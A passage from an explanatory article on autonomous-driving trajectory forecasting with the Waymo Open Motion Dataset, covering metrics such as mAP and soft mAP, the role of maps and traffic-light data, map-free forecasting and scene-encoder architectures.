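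A sensible forecast can also count as an overlap. Suppose a model predicts that vehicle A goes first at a crossing, but in the recording vehicle B went first. A's predicted box may run into the recorded B, even though B's driver would have waited if A had gone first. The overlap rate therefore counts both physically implausible forecasts and ordinary mistakes about who goes first.

Simple methods do badly on this measure. Ettinger and colleagues found that, on the standard validation set, a constant-velocity forecast produced overlaps for 38.4 per cent of vehicles, and an LSTM that used no information about other agents produced them for 27.9 per cent. In the interactive set, the figures were 44.2 and 36.3 per cent.

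### Building up mean average precision

Distance errors and the miss rate do not use confidence scores, and the overlap rate uses them only to pick one trajectory. Mean average precision (mAP) uses all the scores. Ettinger and colleagues adapted it from object detection, where a good detector finds most of the objects in an image and raises few false alarms.

Waymo first sorts the recorded trajectories by shape into eight buckets. One holds stationary agents, and three hold roughly straight paths that drift left, drift right or do neither. The other four hold left turns, right turns, left U-turns and right U-turns. A Waymo patent application by Ettinger and Anguelov (2022), *Evaluating Multi-modal Trajectory Predictions For Autonomous Driving*, describes one way to do this. Each bucket has a template trajectory, and a recorded trajectory goes into the bucket whose template ends closest to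 it.

Next, Waymo labels each prediction using the same box as for the miss rate. For each agent, the most confident prediction inside the box is the true positive, and any prediction outside it is a false positive. Other predictions inside the box count as false positives in mAP but are ignored in soft mAP.

Waymo then puts the predictions for all agents in a bucket into one list, sorted from the highest confidence to the lowest. For each confidence threshold *c*, let TP(*c*) and FP(*c*) be the numbers of true and false positives with a confidence of at least *c*, and let *N* be the number of recorded trajectories in the bucket. Then

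precision(*c*) = TP(*c*) / (TP(*c*) + FP(*c*))

recall(*c*) = TP(*c*) / *N*.

Precision is the share of predictions above the confidence threshold that are right, and recall is the share of recorded trajectories that those predictions match. Lowering the threshold never lowers recall, but precision may go up or down. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve. Waymo smooths the curve by replacing the precision at each level of recall with the highest precision at that level or above. The area under the smoothed curve is the average precision, which lies between 0 and 1.

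Waymo illustrates this with a single pair of agents and four joint predictions, with confidences of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the second is a hit. Precision is 0 after the first prediction, 50 per cent after the second, 33.3 per cent after the third and 25 per cent after the fourth. Recall rises from 0 to 100 per cent at the second prediction, so the average precision is 0.5. When a bucket contains one recorded outcome, average precision equals 1 divided by the rank of the first hit. A correct prediction ranked sixth would therefore score 0.17, although minADE would be the same if it were ranked first.

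The mAP for one agent type at one time mark is the mean of the average precisions in up to eight buckets. The final score also averages over three agent types and three time marks, so it is the mean of up to 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 average precisions.

### An example with two cars

Suppose two cars, A and B, turn left and are the only agents in the left-turn bucket. The model predicts two trajectories for each car. Both of A's trajectories turn left, at slightly different speeds, and both are hits. B's higher-confidence trajectory goes straight and is a miss, but its other trajectory turns left and is a hit.

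| Confidence | Prediction | Label in mAP | Recall | Precision in mAP | Precision in soft mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A turns left | true positive | 1/2 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| 0.5 | B goes straight | false positive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | A turns left, more slowly | false positive | 1/2 | 1/3 | ignored |
| 0.2 | B turns left | true positive | 2/2 | 2/4 | 2/3 |

In mAP, precision is 1 over the first half of the recall axis and 0.5 over the second half, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In soft mAP, precision over the second half is 2/3, which gives an average of 0.83. The difference comes entirely from A's second left turn, which only mAP counts as an error.

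Waymo introduced soft mAP in March 2022. Ettinger and Anguelov explain that it avoids penalising a model for extra trajectories that match what happened. Each extra match still uses one of the model's six predictions, which could have covered another possible future. The ranking rules have changed over the years, and the leaderboards now rank entries by soft mAP, then by miss rate.

Swapping the model's two confidences for B, so that turning left gets 0.5 and going straight gets 0.2, moves the two true positives to the top of the list and raises both scores to 1. minADE, minFDE and the miss rate don't change because the trajectories are the same.

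B's confidences can also affect the score when their order stays the same. If the model gives 0.9 to going straight and 0.7 to turning left, B's false positive moves ahead of A's true positive, and both scores fall to 0.67. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) points out that average precision depends on this ranking across all agents and scenes, which makes it hard to optimise for one agent at a time. A model has to rank each agent's futures and also be less confident about agents that are hard to predict. *ModeSeq* (2024), which describes another forecaster tested on WOMD, says that both forms of mAP penalise confident misses and low-confidence hits.

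### Why distance errors were not enough

Adding a trajectory cannot raise minADE. If the new trajectory is closer to the actual path than all the others, the error falls; otherwise, it stays the same. A model can therefore improve its score by outputting more trajectories, even if each one is no more accurate.

A fast car on a known road might be equally likely to end up anywhere along a 40-metre stretch. A model that makes one guess, in the middle, has an expected final error of 10 metres. With *K* guesses spread evenly, the error is 40/(4*K*), so three guesses reduce it to 3.3 metres and six to 1.7 metres. Going from three guesses to six raises the hit rate only from 90 per cent to 100, because the longitudinal limit for a fast car is 6 metres in either direction. It also lowers the precision of the complete list from 30 per cent to 17, because mAP counts at most one guess as a true positive.

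Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of predictions made by their best LSTM baseline and measured minADE and mAP at each time mark. The distance error, minADE, kept falling as the model made more predictions. But mAP was highest with three predictions at 3 and 5 seconds, and with six at 8 seconds, when the future is more uncertain. In the precision-recall curves for vehicles at 3 seconds, more predictions increased recall but reduced the area under the curve.

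The experiment supports the view that minADE alone is an incomplete measure, but it doesn't show that mAP penalises extra predictions as such. If a model adds a trajectory with a lower confidence than everything else in the list, the new entry comes last and can't reduce the area under the curve. A model that ranks its predictions well can therefore fill all six places without lowering its mAP. The baseline's mAP must have fallen because it gave its additional trajectories too much confidence or because its other trajectories became worse.

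The two kinds of score can diverge, as the same baseline's results show. On the standard test set at 8 seconds, it missed 13 per cent of pedestrians and 24 per cent of vehicles, and its distance error for pedestrians was less than half that for vehicles. Yet its mAP was slightly lower for pedestrians, at 0.22 against 0.24. Its six trajectories for a pedestrian usually included a good one, but it wasn't good at ranking that one first.

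Testing a forecaster in simulation takes a lot of computation, so Ettinger and Anguelov also propose using the score as a filter. A new forecaster would go on to simulation, or into a car, only if its score passed a threshold or beat the current system's by a set margin. Other conditions, such as speed, could also apply. The filter's usefulness depends on whether a better mAP leads to better driving, and the patent application gives no evidence on that. Waymo's simulation benchmark uses a separate realism score.

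Distance errors such as minFDE are still used alongside mAP, but the two can favor opposite kinds of forecasts. Knoche and colleagues note that minFDE rewards several guesses close to the most likely future, while mAP and the miss rate reward guesses that are spread out.

### Ranks, rare manoeuvres and pairs

Ettinger and colleagues describe mAP as a measure of how well a model's confidence scores are calibrated. A model is usually called calibrated if futures it gives a 30 per cent probability happen 30 per cent of the time. mAP doesn't test this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten, or squaring them all, leaves mAP unchanged. So Waymo doesn't require an agent's scores to add up to 1, and *TrajFlow* (2025), a paper on a more recent forecaster, says only that the scores must preserve the relative ranking.

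A planner should respond differently to a pedestrian with a 2 per cent chance of stepping into the road than to one with a 40 per cent chance. But a model can get these probabilities badly wrong and still have a perfect mAP, because mAP uses them only to rank predictions. Some earlier work instead measured the probability that a forecaster assigned to what really happened. That requires a full probability distribution, which Waymo's submission format doesn't include.

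Vehicles mostly drive straight, so a score from a single list of all trajectories would barely reflect performance on U-turns. Averaging over buckets gives U-turns the same weight as driving straight, and a model can't reach a high score by handling only the common cases. But a small number of recordings can then have a large effect. A rise of 0.24 in average precision for right U-turns by cyclists, at all three time marks, would raise the final score by 0.01, as much as a rise of 0.01 in every bucket for every agent type. Ettinger and Anguelov mention weighting the buckets by the number of recorded trajectories in them, which would reduce this effect but let ordinary driving dominate the score again.

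The buckets are harder to interpret for pairs, because Waymo assigns each pair to a bucket according to the trajectory of its first agent, a choice it calls arbitrary. If the first agent drives straight while the second makes a U-turn, the pair counts as straight driving, and the U-turn loses the extra weight that the buckets were supposed to give it. The order of the agents is the same for every entrant, so it doesn't favour one model over another.

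## What lanes, stop signs and traffic lights add to a forecast

A WOMD forecaster receives one second of past motion, which is often too short to show whether a car approaching a junction will turn, stop or drive through. The road layout and the traffic lights make some of these futures much more likely than others. WOMD supplies a map with every scene, along with any traffic light states that the recording car detected.

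### What the map contains

Ettinger and colleagues stored the map as 3D lines and outlines, with a point every half metre along each curve. Waymo later added driveway entrances and links between lanes.

| Feature | What WOMD records | What it suggests about motion |
|---|---|---|
| Lane centre | A line along the middle of the lane, with links to the lanes before, after and beside it | The path and direction a vehicle will probably take, and the lanes it can reach next |
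| Lane boundary | A line and its marking, such as broken white or double yellow | Whether a vehicle is likely to cross into the next lane |
| Road edge | A line | Where the drivable surface ends |
| Crosswalk | An outline | Where pedestrians may cross and vehicles may wait for them |
| Speed bump | An outline | Where vehicles slow down |
| Stop sign | A position | Where vehicles should stop before they continue |
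| Driveway | An outline of the entrance | Where vehicles may leave or join the road between junctions |
| Traffic light | Its state at each time step and the lanes it controls | Whether vehicles in those lanes may go |

The dataset represents each road as a series of connected lane segments, as Yan, Liang and colleagues explain in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*. At a junction, several segments start at the same point and lead in different directions. The dataset does not mark junctions, so a forecasting model has to learn to recognize them from this pattern.

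### From a lane to a list of vectors

Gao and colleagues, whose VectorNet replaced map images with polylines, cut each curve into short straight pieces of equal length. Each piece becomes a vector

**v**ᵢ = [**d**ᵢˢ, **d**ᵢᵉ, **a**ᵢ, *j*],

where **d**ᵢˢ and **d**ᵢᵉ are the coordinates of its start and end, **a**ᵢ holds attributes such as the type of road feature or the speed limit, and *j* is the number of the polyline it belongs to. In a past trajectory, each vector covers a tenth of a second.

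A 30-metre lane with a point every half metre has 60 of these vectors. VectorNet puts the agent it is forecasting at the origin and rotates the map to match the agent's heading. If the lane runs straight ahead, a vector that begins 5 metres in front of the agent might be [(5, 0), (5.5, 0), lane centre with a 50 km/h limit, 7]. In an oncoming lane, each vector's start and end points would be swapped, so the vectors also give the direction of travel.

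The network summarises a polyline by first passing every vector through a few shared layers, which turn it into a list of features. For each feature, the network finds the highest value among the polyline's vectors, and it appends these maxima to every vector's list. If two vectors have the features (1, 4) and (3, 2), the maxima are (3, 4), and the lists become (1, 4, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 3, 4). Each list now includes some information about the whole lane. After three rounds, the network takes the maximum of each feature over all the vectors one last time and passes the result to the attention step as the polyline's summary.

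The number *j* groups vectors into polylines but doesn't record which lane leads into which. VectorNet has to infer this from the coordinates, since one lane ends where the next begins. To encourage this, Gao and colleagues hid the features of random polylines during training and had the network reconstruct them from the rest of the scene. On Argoverse, this lowered the error after 3 seconds from 3.84 to 3.67 metres.

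VectorNet's comparison with image-based models shows why pictures of maps fell out of favour. Doubling the width and height of the image from 200 to 400 pixels quadrupled the computation, but the error on Argoverse fell only from 4.96 to 4.94 metres. A filter of fixed size also covers less ground when the pixels are finer. Collecting image features all along the agent's past path reduced the error more, to 4.49 metres, but this was still well above VectorNet's 3.67.

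On Waymo's own data, however, the best image network and VectorNet had the same error, 1.00 metre. Gao and colleagues point out that this dataset had a natural mix of traffic, including many stationary vehicles, which an image network handles easily. Argoverse consists of selected manoeuvres. So the vector format probably improves accuracy most when a forecast depends on distant parts of the road.

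The saving in computation also depends on the number of agents in the scene. VectorNet needs 0.041 billion arithmetic operations per agent, compared with 10.56 billion for the image network. But VectorNet recentres the map on each agent and repeats the computation, while the image network can reuse one picture for all of them. On these figures, the two would need the same amount of computation at about 260 agents, far more than most scenes contain.

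### One car at a junction

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with traffic lights at 12 metres per second and is 40 metres from the stop line. If it keeps its speed, it will travel 96 metres in 8 seconds. Without a map, a forecaster has to spread its six trajectories over a wide range of directions.

The links between lanes narrow a car's possible paths to a few routes. If the car's lane connects to one lane that goes straight and another that turns right, those two routes are the most likely, and the map gives their exact shape. A left turn is unlikely because no link leads there.

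The stop line marks where the car would wait. Yan and colleagues place it at the start of the lane segments that cross the junction. To stop there from 12 metres per second, starting 40 metres away, the car has to brake at 12²/(2 × 40) = 1.8 metres per second squared, which takes 6.7 seconds. Braking to a stop adds a second possible speed profile to each route.

A red light makes that second profile the likely one. A car that stops ends up 56 metres short of one that drives through, and the benchmark's longitudinal limit is 6 metres at most, so a forecast that gets this wrong is a clear miss. But if the light turns green after 3 seconds, the car will have covered 28 metres and slowed to 6.6 metres per second. If it then accelerates back to its old speed at 1.5 metres per second squared, it ends about 78 metres from where it began. So a car facing a red light at the start of the forecast could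 end up anywhere from 40 to 78 metres ahead. It could also still turn right, since many US junctions allow that on red.

A stop sign leaves less doubt about whether the car should stop. The main uncertainty is how long it will wait for other traffic.

### What the 2021 ablation found

In an ablation study, researchers remove parts of a model or its input and measure how much worse the model performs. Ettinger and colleagues ran one when they released WOMD. Their simplest network was an LSTM that received only the past second of motion of the agent being forecast and produced six trajectories. They then added encoders for the map (modelled on VectorNet), the traffic lights and the other agents. The table gives minADE in metres at 8 seconds on the standard validation set.

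| Information besides the agent's own past | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 | 0.73 | 1.86 |
| Other agents | 1.67 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| Map | 1.54 | 0.66 | 1.36 |
| Map and lights | 1.52 | 0.65 | 1.34 |
| Map and other agents | 1.36 | 0.63 | 1.29 |
| Map, lights and other agents | 1.34 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

On its own, the map reduced the error by 41 per cent for vehicles, 27 per cent for cyclists and 10 per cent for pedestrians. This order makes sense because lanes constrain cars more than bicycles and have little to do with where people walk. The map also cut the miss rate for vehicles from 67 to 32 per cent.

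The map helps less when the network already uses information about other agents. Adding the map to the simplest network reduces the error for vehicles by 1.09 metres, but adding it to a network that already uses other agents reduces the error by only 0.31. The map and the other agents provide much of the same information, since cars driving along a road trace out its lanes. The measured gain from the map therefore depends on whether researchers add it before or after the other agents. Gao and colleagues always added the map first. On Argoverse, the map reduced VectorNet's final error from 5.24 to 3.94 metres, and adding the other agents then reduced it by only another 0.10.

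In the interactive split, adding the map reduced the joint error for pairs of vehicles from 4.16 to 2.94 metres. Adding traffic lights to a model that already used the map and other agents reduced it only from 2.45 to 2.42 metres. The lights increased the error from 2.22 to 2.73 metres for pairs with a pedestrian, and from 3.02 to 3.16 metres for pairs with a cyclist. There are few such pairs and the study gives no margins of error, so these increases may be due to chance. The small improvement for vehicles may be too.

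These figures are dated, since nobody competing on WOMD today would enter an LSTM of this kind. *Motion Perceiver* (2023) later ran an ablation on WOMD too, but its model predicts which patches of ground road users will occupy instead of a path for each agent. Adding the map and the lights had a larger effect on later time steps than on earlier ones. This fits the junction example, in which stopping and driving through take several seconds to look different. Because the study added the map and the lights together, it doesn't show what the lights contributed.

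### Why the lights helped so little

A red light can move a car's end point by more than 50 metres, so an average gain of 0.02 metres is surprising. One reason is that about a third of WOMD's windows contain no junction with lights, which lowers the average gain.

The minADE score might also hide the benefit of traffic lights. With six trajectories, a forecaster can cover both stopping and driving through, so the light would mainly affect the confidence scores, which minADE ignores. This is probably not the full explanation, because mAP does use confidence scores and didn't clearly improve when the network received the lights. With other agents included, mAP for vehicles rose from 0.22 to 0.23, but without them it fell from 0.19 to 0.18. For cyclists, it rose by 0.03 with other agents and fell by 0.02 without them.

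Another explanation is that the forecaster receives only the present state of the light, while the car's path depends on when the light changes. *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (2019) tested models that received the future states too. Over 5 seconds, their errors were roughly 1.5 to 30 times smaller than those of models without any information about lights. In a 15-second case where the light went from green through yellow to red, the errors were 9 to 150 times smaller. Because the models used for comparison lacked even the present state, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the future states.

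Ettinger and colleagues' ablation does not support the idea that the motion of other cars makes the lights redundant. A forecaster might infer that the light is red from cars braking ahead. If so, the lights should help more when the network has no information about other agents. For vehicles, however, the gain from adding lights was 0.02 metres with or without that information. In the interactive split, it was 0.02 metres without other agents and 0.03 metres with them. The agent's own motion might still make the lights redundant, because its past second was always part of the input. A car standing still at a stop line has probably met a red light, and one that crosses the line at speed has probably met a green one.

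The last candidate is that the light data were too poor to be useful, and here the evidence is strong.

### Gaps and errors in the signal data

Yan and colleagues found that 71.7 per cent of the traffic light states were unknown or missing in the training and validation sets, which contain more than 360,000 windows with signalled junctions. The recording car's cameras capture the lights for its own approach, so the lights for cross traffic are mostly absent. A forecaster therefore often has no light state for the cars that might cross the recording car's path.

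Some of the recorded light states are also wrong. In 15.7 per cent of the windows, at least one vehicle crossed a stop line while its recorded light was red, far more often than real drivers run red lights. In one scene, several vehicles cross at high speed under a light recorded as red. A network trained on such scenes will learn that a red light only weakly predicts that a car will stop.

To fill the gaps, Yan and colleagues inferred the colour of the lights from how vehicles moved. They first found the junctions by looking for lanes that split from or merge into a single point. For each movement through a junction, such as a left turn from the south, they averaged the speed and acceleration of approaching vehicles from one second before to one second after each moment, giving more weight to vehicles near the stop line. They took acceleration above 0.5 metres per second squared or a speed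 above 3.5 metres per second as a sign of green. They took braking harder than 2 metres per second squared or a speed below 0.5 metres per second as a sign of red. They left out vehicles turning right, which may move under either colour.

The method replaces a recorded state with an estimate only if the evidence from the vehicles is strong enough. It then makes the lights at each junction consistent. Most US signals follow a standard scheme that prevents conflicting movements from having green at the same time and permits only ten combinations at an ordinary four-way junction. The method picks the combination that best fits the recorded and estimated states, removes phases of three seconds or less, and inserts two seconds of yellow at the end of each green.

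Since nobody knows the true traffic light states in WOMD, Yan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They hid 80 per cent of the states for other approaches and corrupted 5 per cent of the observed ones. The method correctly recovered between 96.1 and 97.7 per cent of all states under three timing plans. However, they chose its thresholds from 960 combinations on the same simulated junction, so accuracy may be lower elsewhere. They expect worse results at junctions with five or more approaches or unusual layouts.

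On WOMD, the share of windows with apparent red-light running fell from 15.7 to 2.9 per cent. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method treats a car crossing at speed as a sign that the light is green. It therefore removes violations almost by design, including some that really happened.

A forecaster also can't simply take the corrected lights as input, because each estimate uses up to a second of later motion. If a waiting car moves off half a second after the forecast begins, the corrected light may already be green, which reveals part of the motion the forecaster is supposed to predict. The method can't correct the test set either, since Waymo withholds the future motion. Yan and colleagues judged the corrections by simulation and by traffic violations, without retraining any forecaster. It is still unknown how much a complete record of the lights would improve forecasts.

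The better time alignment in version 1.3.0 should remove some of the errors, since drivers who set off promptly on green appear to run a red light if the change is recorded a second late. It doesn't supply light states the cameras never captured. Waymo also kept the leaderboards on version 1.2 when it released the update.

### Forecasting without a prepared map

High-definition (HD) maps, which record lanes and markings to within centimetres, are expensive to make and keep current, and they limit a car to the areas they cover. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast without them, sometimes using only the agents' motion. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) explains that the model then has to infer more about where each agent is going from its past motion, and work out which agents affect which others without knowing the lanes.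 The 2021 ablation gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost without a map. For vehicles, the network with other agents but no map or lights had an error of 1.67 metres, 23 per cent more than with the map.

According to *SIPTraj* (2026), most recent map-free methods use a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid of features computed from camera and lidar data. *BEVTraj* (2025), one such method, keeps information about road edges and drivable areas that agent tracks reveal only indirectly.

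A third approach builds a vector map while driving. *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (Gu, Song et al., 2024) combined four such mapping models with two forecasters, HiVT and DenseTNT, on nuScenes. The mappers used camera images to draw polylines in a 60 by 30 metre area around the car. The forecasters then predicted 3 seconds of motion from 2 seconds of history. HiVT, a transformer, had a minADE of about 0.4 metres with every mapper. DenseTNT depends far more on the map because it picks likely end points along the lanes. A forecast counts as a miss in these tests if its end point is more than 2 metres off.

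| Map given to DenseTNT | minADE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 1.09 m | 35% |
| MapTRv2 | 1.21 m | 41% |
| StreamMapNet, which remembers earlier frames | 0.95 m | 26% |
| MapTRv2 with lane centres | 0.85 m | 15% |
| Prepared map with true lane centres | 0.88 m | 19% |

Lane centres made the biggest difference. The map built from cameras gave better forecasts than the prepared one. Gu and colleagues think this is because the mapper sometimes mistakenly draws several centre lines in one lane, which gives DenseTNT more end points to choose from. More accurate maps don't always give better forecasts. Both forecasters did slightly worse with MapTRv2 than with MapTR, although MapTRv2's maps are much more accurate.

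Gu and colleagues' main proposal was that the mapper should also state how sure it is of each point. For each coordinate, it outputs a position *μ* and a width *b*, and the training loss for a true position *v* is

log(2*b*) + |*v* − *μ*| / *b*.

If a point is off by half a metre, the loss is 3.4 with *b* = 0.1, 1.6 with *b* = 2, and at its minimum of 1 with *b* = 0.5, where the width equals the error. The mapper therefore learns to output large widths where it tends to be wrong, such as behind parked cars or far from the cameras. The forecaster receives the widths with the map, so it can rely less on the doubtful parts. HiVT's miss rate fell by 7 to 15 per cent, depending on the mapper. DenseTNT's results ranged from 8 per cent fewer misses to 5 per cent more.

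In *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined when the widths help by comparing how far the ego vehicle turned in the past 2 seconds with how far it turned in the next 2. In the 52 per cent of cases where the two were nearly equal, the widths made the forecast slightly worse (0.349 metres against 0.347). The widths helped when the car was about to start or finish a turn, when past motion is a poor guide. They therefore ran two forecasts, with and without the widths, and trained a small network to blend them. They also let errors in the two coordinates depend on each other, which suits curved road edges better.

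Their headline result is a 23.6 per cent lower miss rate than the earlier method's, a fall from 20.8 to 15.9 per cent using DenseTNT with lane centres. The comparison is questionable because the 20.8 comes from their own rerun of the earlier method, and Gu and colleagues had reported 15.9 per cent for the same combination. The gains with HiVT are smaller but more convincing. With MapTR, for example, the miss rate fell from 8.2 to 7.6 per cent. HiVT improved more when it received the bird's-eye features directly, which lowered the rate to 7.2 per cent, and combining both ideas lowered it to 6.5 per cent.

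These results are weak evidence about forecasting over WOMD's longer horizon. The online maps reach only 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, and a car can easily travel three times that far in 8 seconds, so a WOMD forecast would soon extend past the edge of the map.

Online maps can also change from one moment to the next. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) shows a lane divider that disappears for a single frame, after which the planner alternates between changing lanes and going straight. In another scene, the mapper detects a junction one frame late, and the forecast for the car ahead is wrong until then. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) adds uncertainty about the type of feature each line represents. In its example scenes, fewer forecasts leave the road where the online map is poor.

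### When the map is out of date

A prepared map can be precise but wrong. Roadworks may close a lane that the map still shows, and a forecaster that relies on the map's lane connections will keep predicting that cars will enter it. *GContextFormer* (2025) warns that outdated or deliberately altered maps can make forecasts fail abruptly.

*Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested forecasters on incomplete maps by deleting up to 10 per cent of the map points around each agent's true path, without retraining the forecasters. The errors of DenseTNT and another map-based model, PRIME, increased several times over. The errors of the paper's own model, which also considers paths that don't follow any lane, rose by only 20 to 30 per cent. Deleting points is a mild test in one respect, because missing points don't lead a forecaster towards a false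 route as an outdated lane does. WOMD doesn't include deliberately outdated maps, so its leaderboards don't show which forecasters would remain accurate with one.

One remedy is to check the map against the sensors. *Mind the map!* (2023) gives an online mapper an old or imperfect map to correct, instead of having it draw everything from scratch. Abdel Madjid and colleagues also favour combining maps with sensor data to deal with closures and changed signs, but note that the extra processing slows the forecast down.

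Forecasts can also help find errors in the map. *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020) looks for places where accurate forecasts repeatedly disagree with the mapped lanes. It suggests giving each lane a weight that falls as the disagreements increase, so that a forecaster gradually stops relying on a lane that drivers no longer use.

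## How a model reads the scene

A forecaster's encoder receives agent tracks, map lines and traffic light states in different formats and combines them mainly through attention. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the number of tokens. A car must forecast many agents several times a second, so much of the research on encoders has tried to reduce this computation without losing accuracy.

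### Tokens and pairs

Wayformer, by Nayakanti and colleagues, treats all its inputs alike. For each agent it forecasts, it takes in the agent's own past and the closest other agents, pieces of road and traffic lights. Agents and lights get one token per time step, while a piece of road gets only one token because it doesn't change. Each type of input has its own list of features, so a separate small layer for each type converts those features into vectors of equal length. The network also adds a learned vector for each token's place in the sequence, because attention alone ignores order.

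Attention then updates every token in several successive layers. The first layer might add information about the state of a traffic light to a pedestrian's token. The second can then use that updated token to add information about both the pedestrian and the light to an approaching car's token.

The network needs a weight for every pair of tokens. Nayakanti and colleagues set upper limits on the inputs from WOMD, which give these totals:

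| Input | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The agent's own past, 11 steps | 11 |
| 64 other agents, 11 steps each | 704 |
| 32 traffic lights, 11 steps each | 352 |
| 512 pieces of road | 512 |
| **Total** | **1,579** |

With 1,579 tokens, every layer has 1,579², or about 2.5 million, pairs of tokens. Wayformer encodes the scene separately for each agent, so eight agents bring the total to about 20 million pairs per layer. Doubling the number of tokens would quadruple both figures.

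### Alternating between time and agents

Scene Transformer computes attention over fewer pairs of tokens because each attention layer works along only one axis, either time or agents. In one layer, each agent's tokens exchange information across time steps. In the next, the tokens of all agents at the same time step exchange information. With 64 agents and 11 steps, full attention has 704² = 495,616 pairs, while one layer of each kind has a combined 64 × 11² + 11 × 64² = 52,800, about a ninth as many. The actual reduction is larger because the network also has placeholders for every future step it must predict.

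The model combines map information with the agents' features through cross-attention, where the queries come from the agents and the keys and values come from the road. All agents share the same road vectors, which stay fixed during these layers.

Alternation also helps the model distinguish between cars. Two cars have identical placeholders for the same future moment, so attention over all the tokens at once would give both the same output. The layers along the time axis prevent this by connecting each placeholder to its own car's past. When Ngiam and colleagues tested replacing each pair of layers with one full attention layer, computation increased and the minADE on Argoverse's validation set rose from 0.609 to 0.639 metres.

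### When to mix the inputs

Nayakanti and colleagues compared three ways of combining the types of input. In late fusion, each type has its own attention encoder, and only the decoder combines them. In early fusion, all tokens go through one shared encoder. Hierarchical fusion divides the layers between separate encoders and a shared one.

Late fusion takes little compute because it leaves out all pairs of tokens of different types. With the limits in the table, it has 11² + 704² + 352² + 512² pairs per layer, or about 880,000, roughly a third of the number in early fusion. But an agent's token gets no information about the road while the network encodes the scene.

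The team trained networks of many sizes on WOMD and plotted minADE against forecast time on a graphics processor (GPU) of the day. Late fusion was best for networks that ran in under 16 milliseconds. Between 16 and 32 milliseconds, hierarchical fusion had lower errors, and above 32 milliseconds early fusion matched hierarchical fusion. When the team instead compared networks by number of parameters, early fusion was best for small networks, and the choice hardly mattered for large ones. Late fusion therefore suits systems that need fast forecasts, but not necessarily those with limited memory.

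Alternating between time and space improved accuracy with both early and late fusion, which surprised the team, but it sped up only late fusion. Early fusion did not get faster because the road has no time steps, so the team had to copy each road token to every step to include it in a shared encoder with a time axis. In the example above, this raises the total from 1,579 tokens to 6,699. A layer across space then has about 4.1 million pairs, and every other part of the network has four times as many tokens to process. Scene Transformer avoids this by keeping the road out of its alternating layers.

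Latent queries worked better. With them, the first layer replaces the list of tokens with a shorter list of learned vectors, each of which gathers information from all the inputs. Wayformer's entry on the WOMD leaderboard used 192 of these vectors, so its first layer has 192 × 1,579, or about 303,000, pairs, and each later layer has only 192², or about 37,000. In the experiments, latent queries made the networks 2 to 16 times faster with little or no loss of accuracy.

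The team chose early fusion with latent queries for the benchmark, mainly because it was as accurate as hierarchical fusion and simpler to build. Baniodeh and colleagues later used early fusion in Waymo's scaling study because it makes few assumptions about how the inputs relate to each other.

### Attention to nearby elements

A lane 150 metres behind a car rarely affects where the car goes next. MTR (Motion Transformer), which won Waymo's prediction challenge in 2022, therefore lets each token attend only to its nearest neighbours. If each of 1,579 tokens had 16 neighbours, a layer would process about 25,000 pairs of tokens instead of 2.5 million. According to *LiMTR* (2024), which extends MTR, restricting attention this way also preserves the local structure of the scene.

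Other forecasting models use similar limits. *Words in Motion* (2024) describes RedMotion, which uses local attention to save memory and removes redundant information from its inputs.

A fast car soon leaves its present surroundings, so the lanes further ahead matter more than the nearest ones. *MGTR* (2023) uses an agent's velocity to project a position ahead of it and selects the map elements closest to that point, so a fast car gets elements from further away than a pedestrian does. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) instead reuses the forecast from the previous moment. It collects the tokens around the end of each predicted trajectory and encodes each of these regions separately, along with the agent's surroundings.

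### Choosing a coordinate frame

All these positions need an origin and a direction. Wayformer and MTR use a separate frame for each agent, as VectorNet did. A left turn then has the same coordinates on any street, and the network doesn't have to learn it again for every compass direction. But the model has to encode the scene again for each agent, so computation grows in proportion to the number of agents, as *ADAPT* (2023) points out. Nayakanti and colleagues list this repeated encoding as a limitation of Wayformer in dense traffic.

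Scene Transformer uses one coordinate frame for the whole scene, centred on the ego vehicle for WOMD, and covers every agent in a single pass. But the same left turn has different coordinates depending on where it happens. According to *SceneMotion* (2024), the network also has to learn to convert from the shared frame to each agent's, because forecasts usually start from the agent's own position.

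Waymo's earlier Wayformer and MotionLM used a separate coordinate frame for each agent, but Baniodeh and colleagues switched to a single frame centred on the ego vehicle. Their 447,000 hours of driving data, compared with only 574 hours in WOMD, probably made the switch easier, because a network that sees enough turns can learn what a turn looks like from every angle.

SceneMotion combines the two approaches. It first encodes a local view for each agent, containing the 128 nearest map polylines and 48 other agents, and then uses six attention blocks to merge the views in a shared frame. *RetroMotion* (2025) does much the same but compresses each local view before merging. Both can relate all the agents to each other, but they still have to encode a separate view for each one.

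### Relative positions

*Query-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced QCNet, which gives every element its own coordinate frame. A lane's frame sits at the lane's entry point and points along the lane. An agent gets a new frame at each time step, based on its current position and heading. The network describes a lane's shape or an agent's velocity within the element's own frame, and adds the relation between two elements only when one attends to the other.

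Four numbers describe that relation: the distance, the direction from one element to the other, the difference in heading and the gap in time. Suppose car A is heading east. At the same moment, car B is 32 metres ahead of it and 24 metres to its left, heading south towards A's path. From A, B is 40 metres away and 37 degrees to the left, their headings differ by 90 degrees, and the time gap is zero. Rotating or shifting the whole map doesn't change any of these numbers.

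When token *i* attends to token *j*, a small network converts these numbers into a vector **r**ᵢⱼ, which QCNet attaches to token *j* before computing its key:

**k**ᵢⱼ = *W* [**x**ⱼ ; **r**ᵢⱼ],

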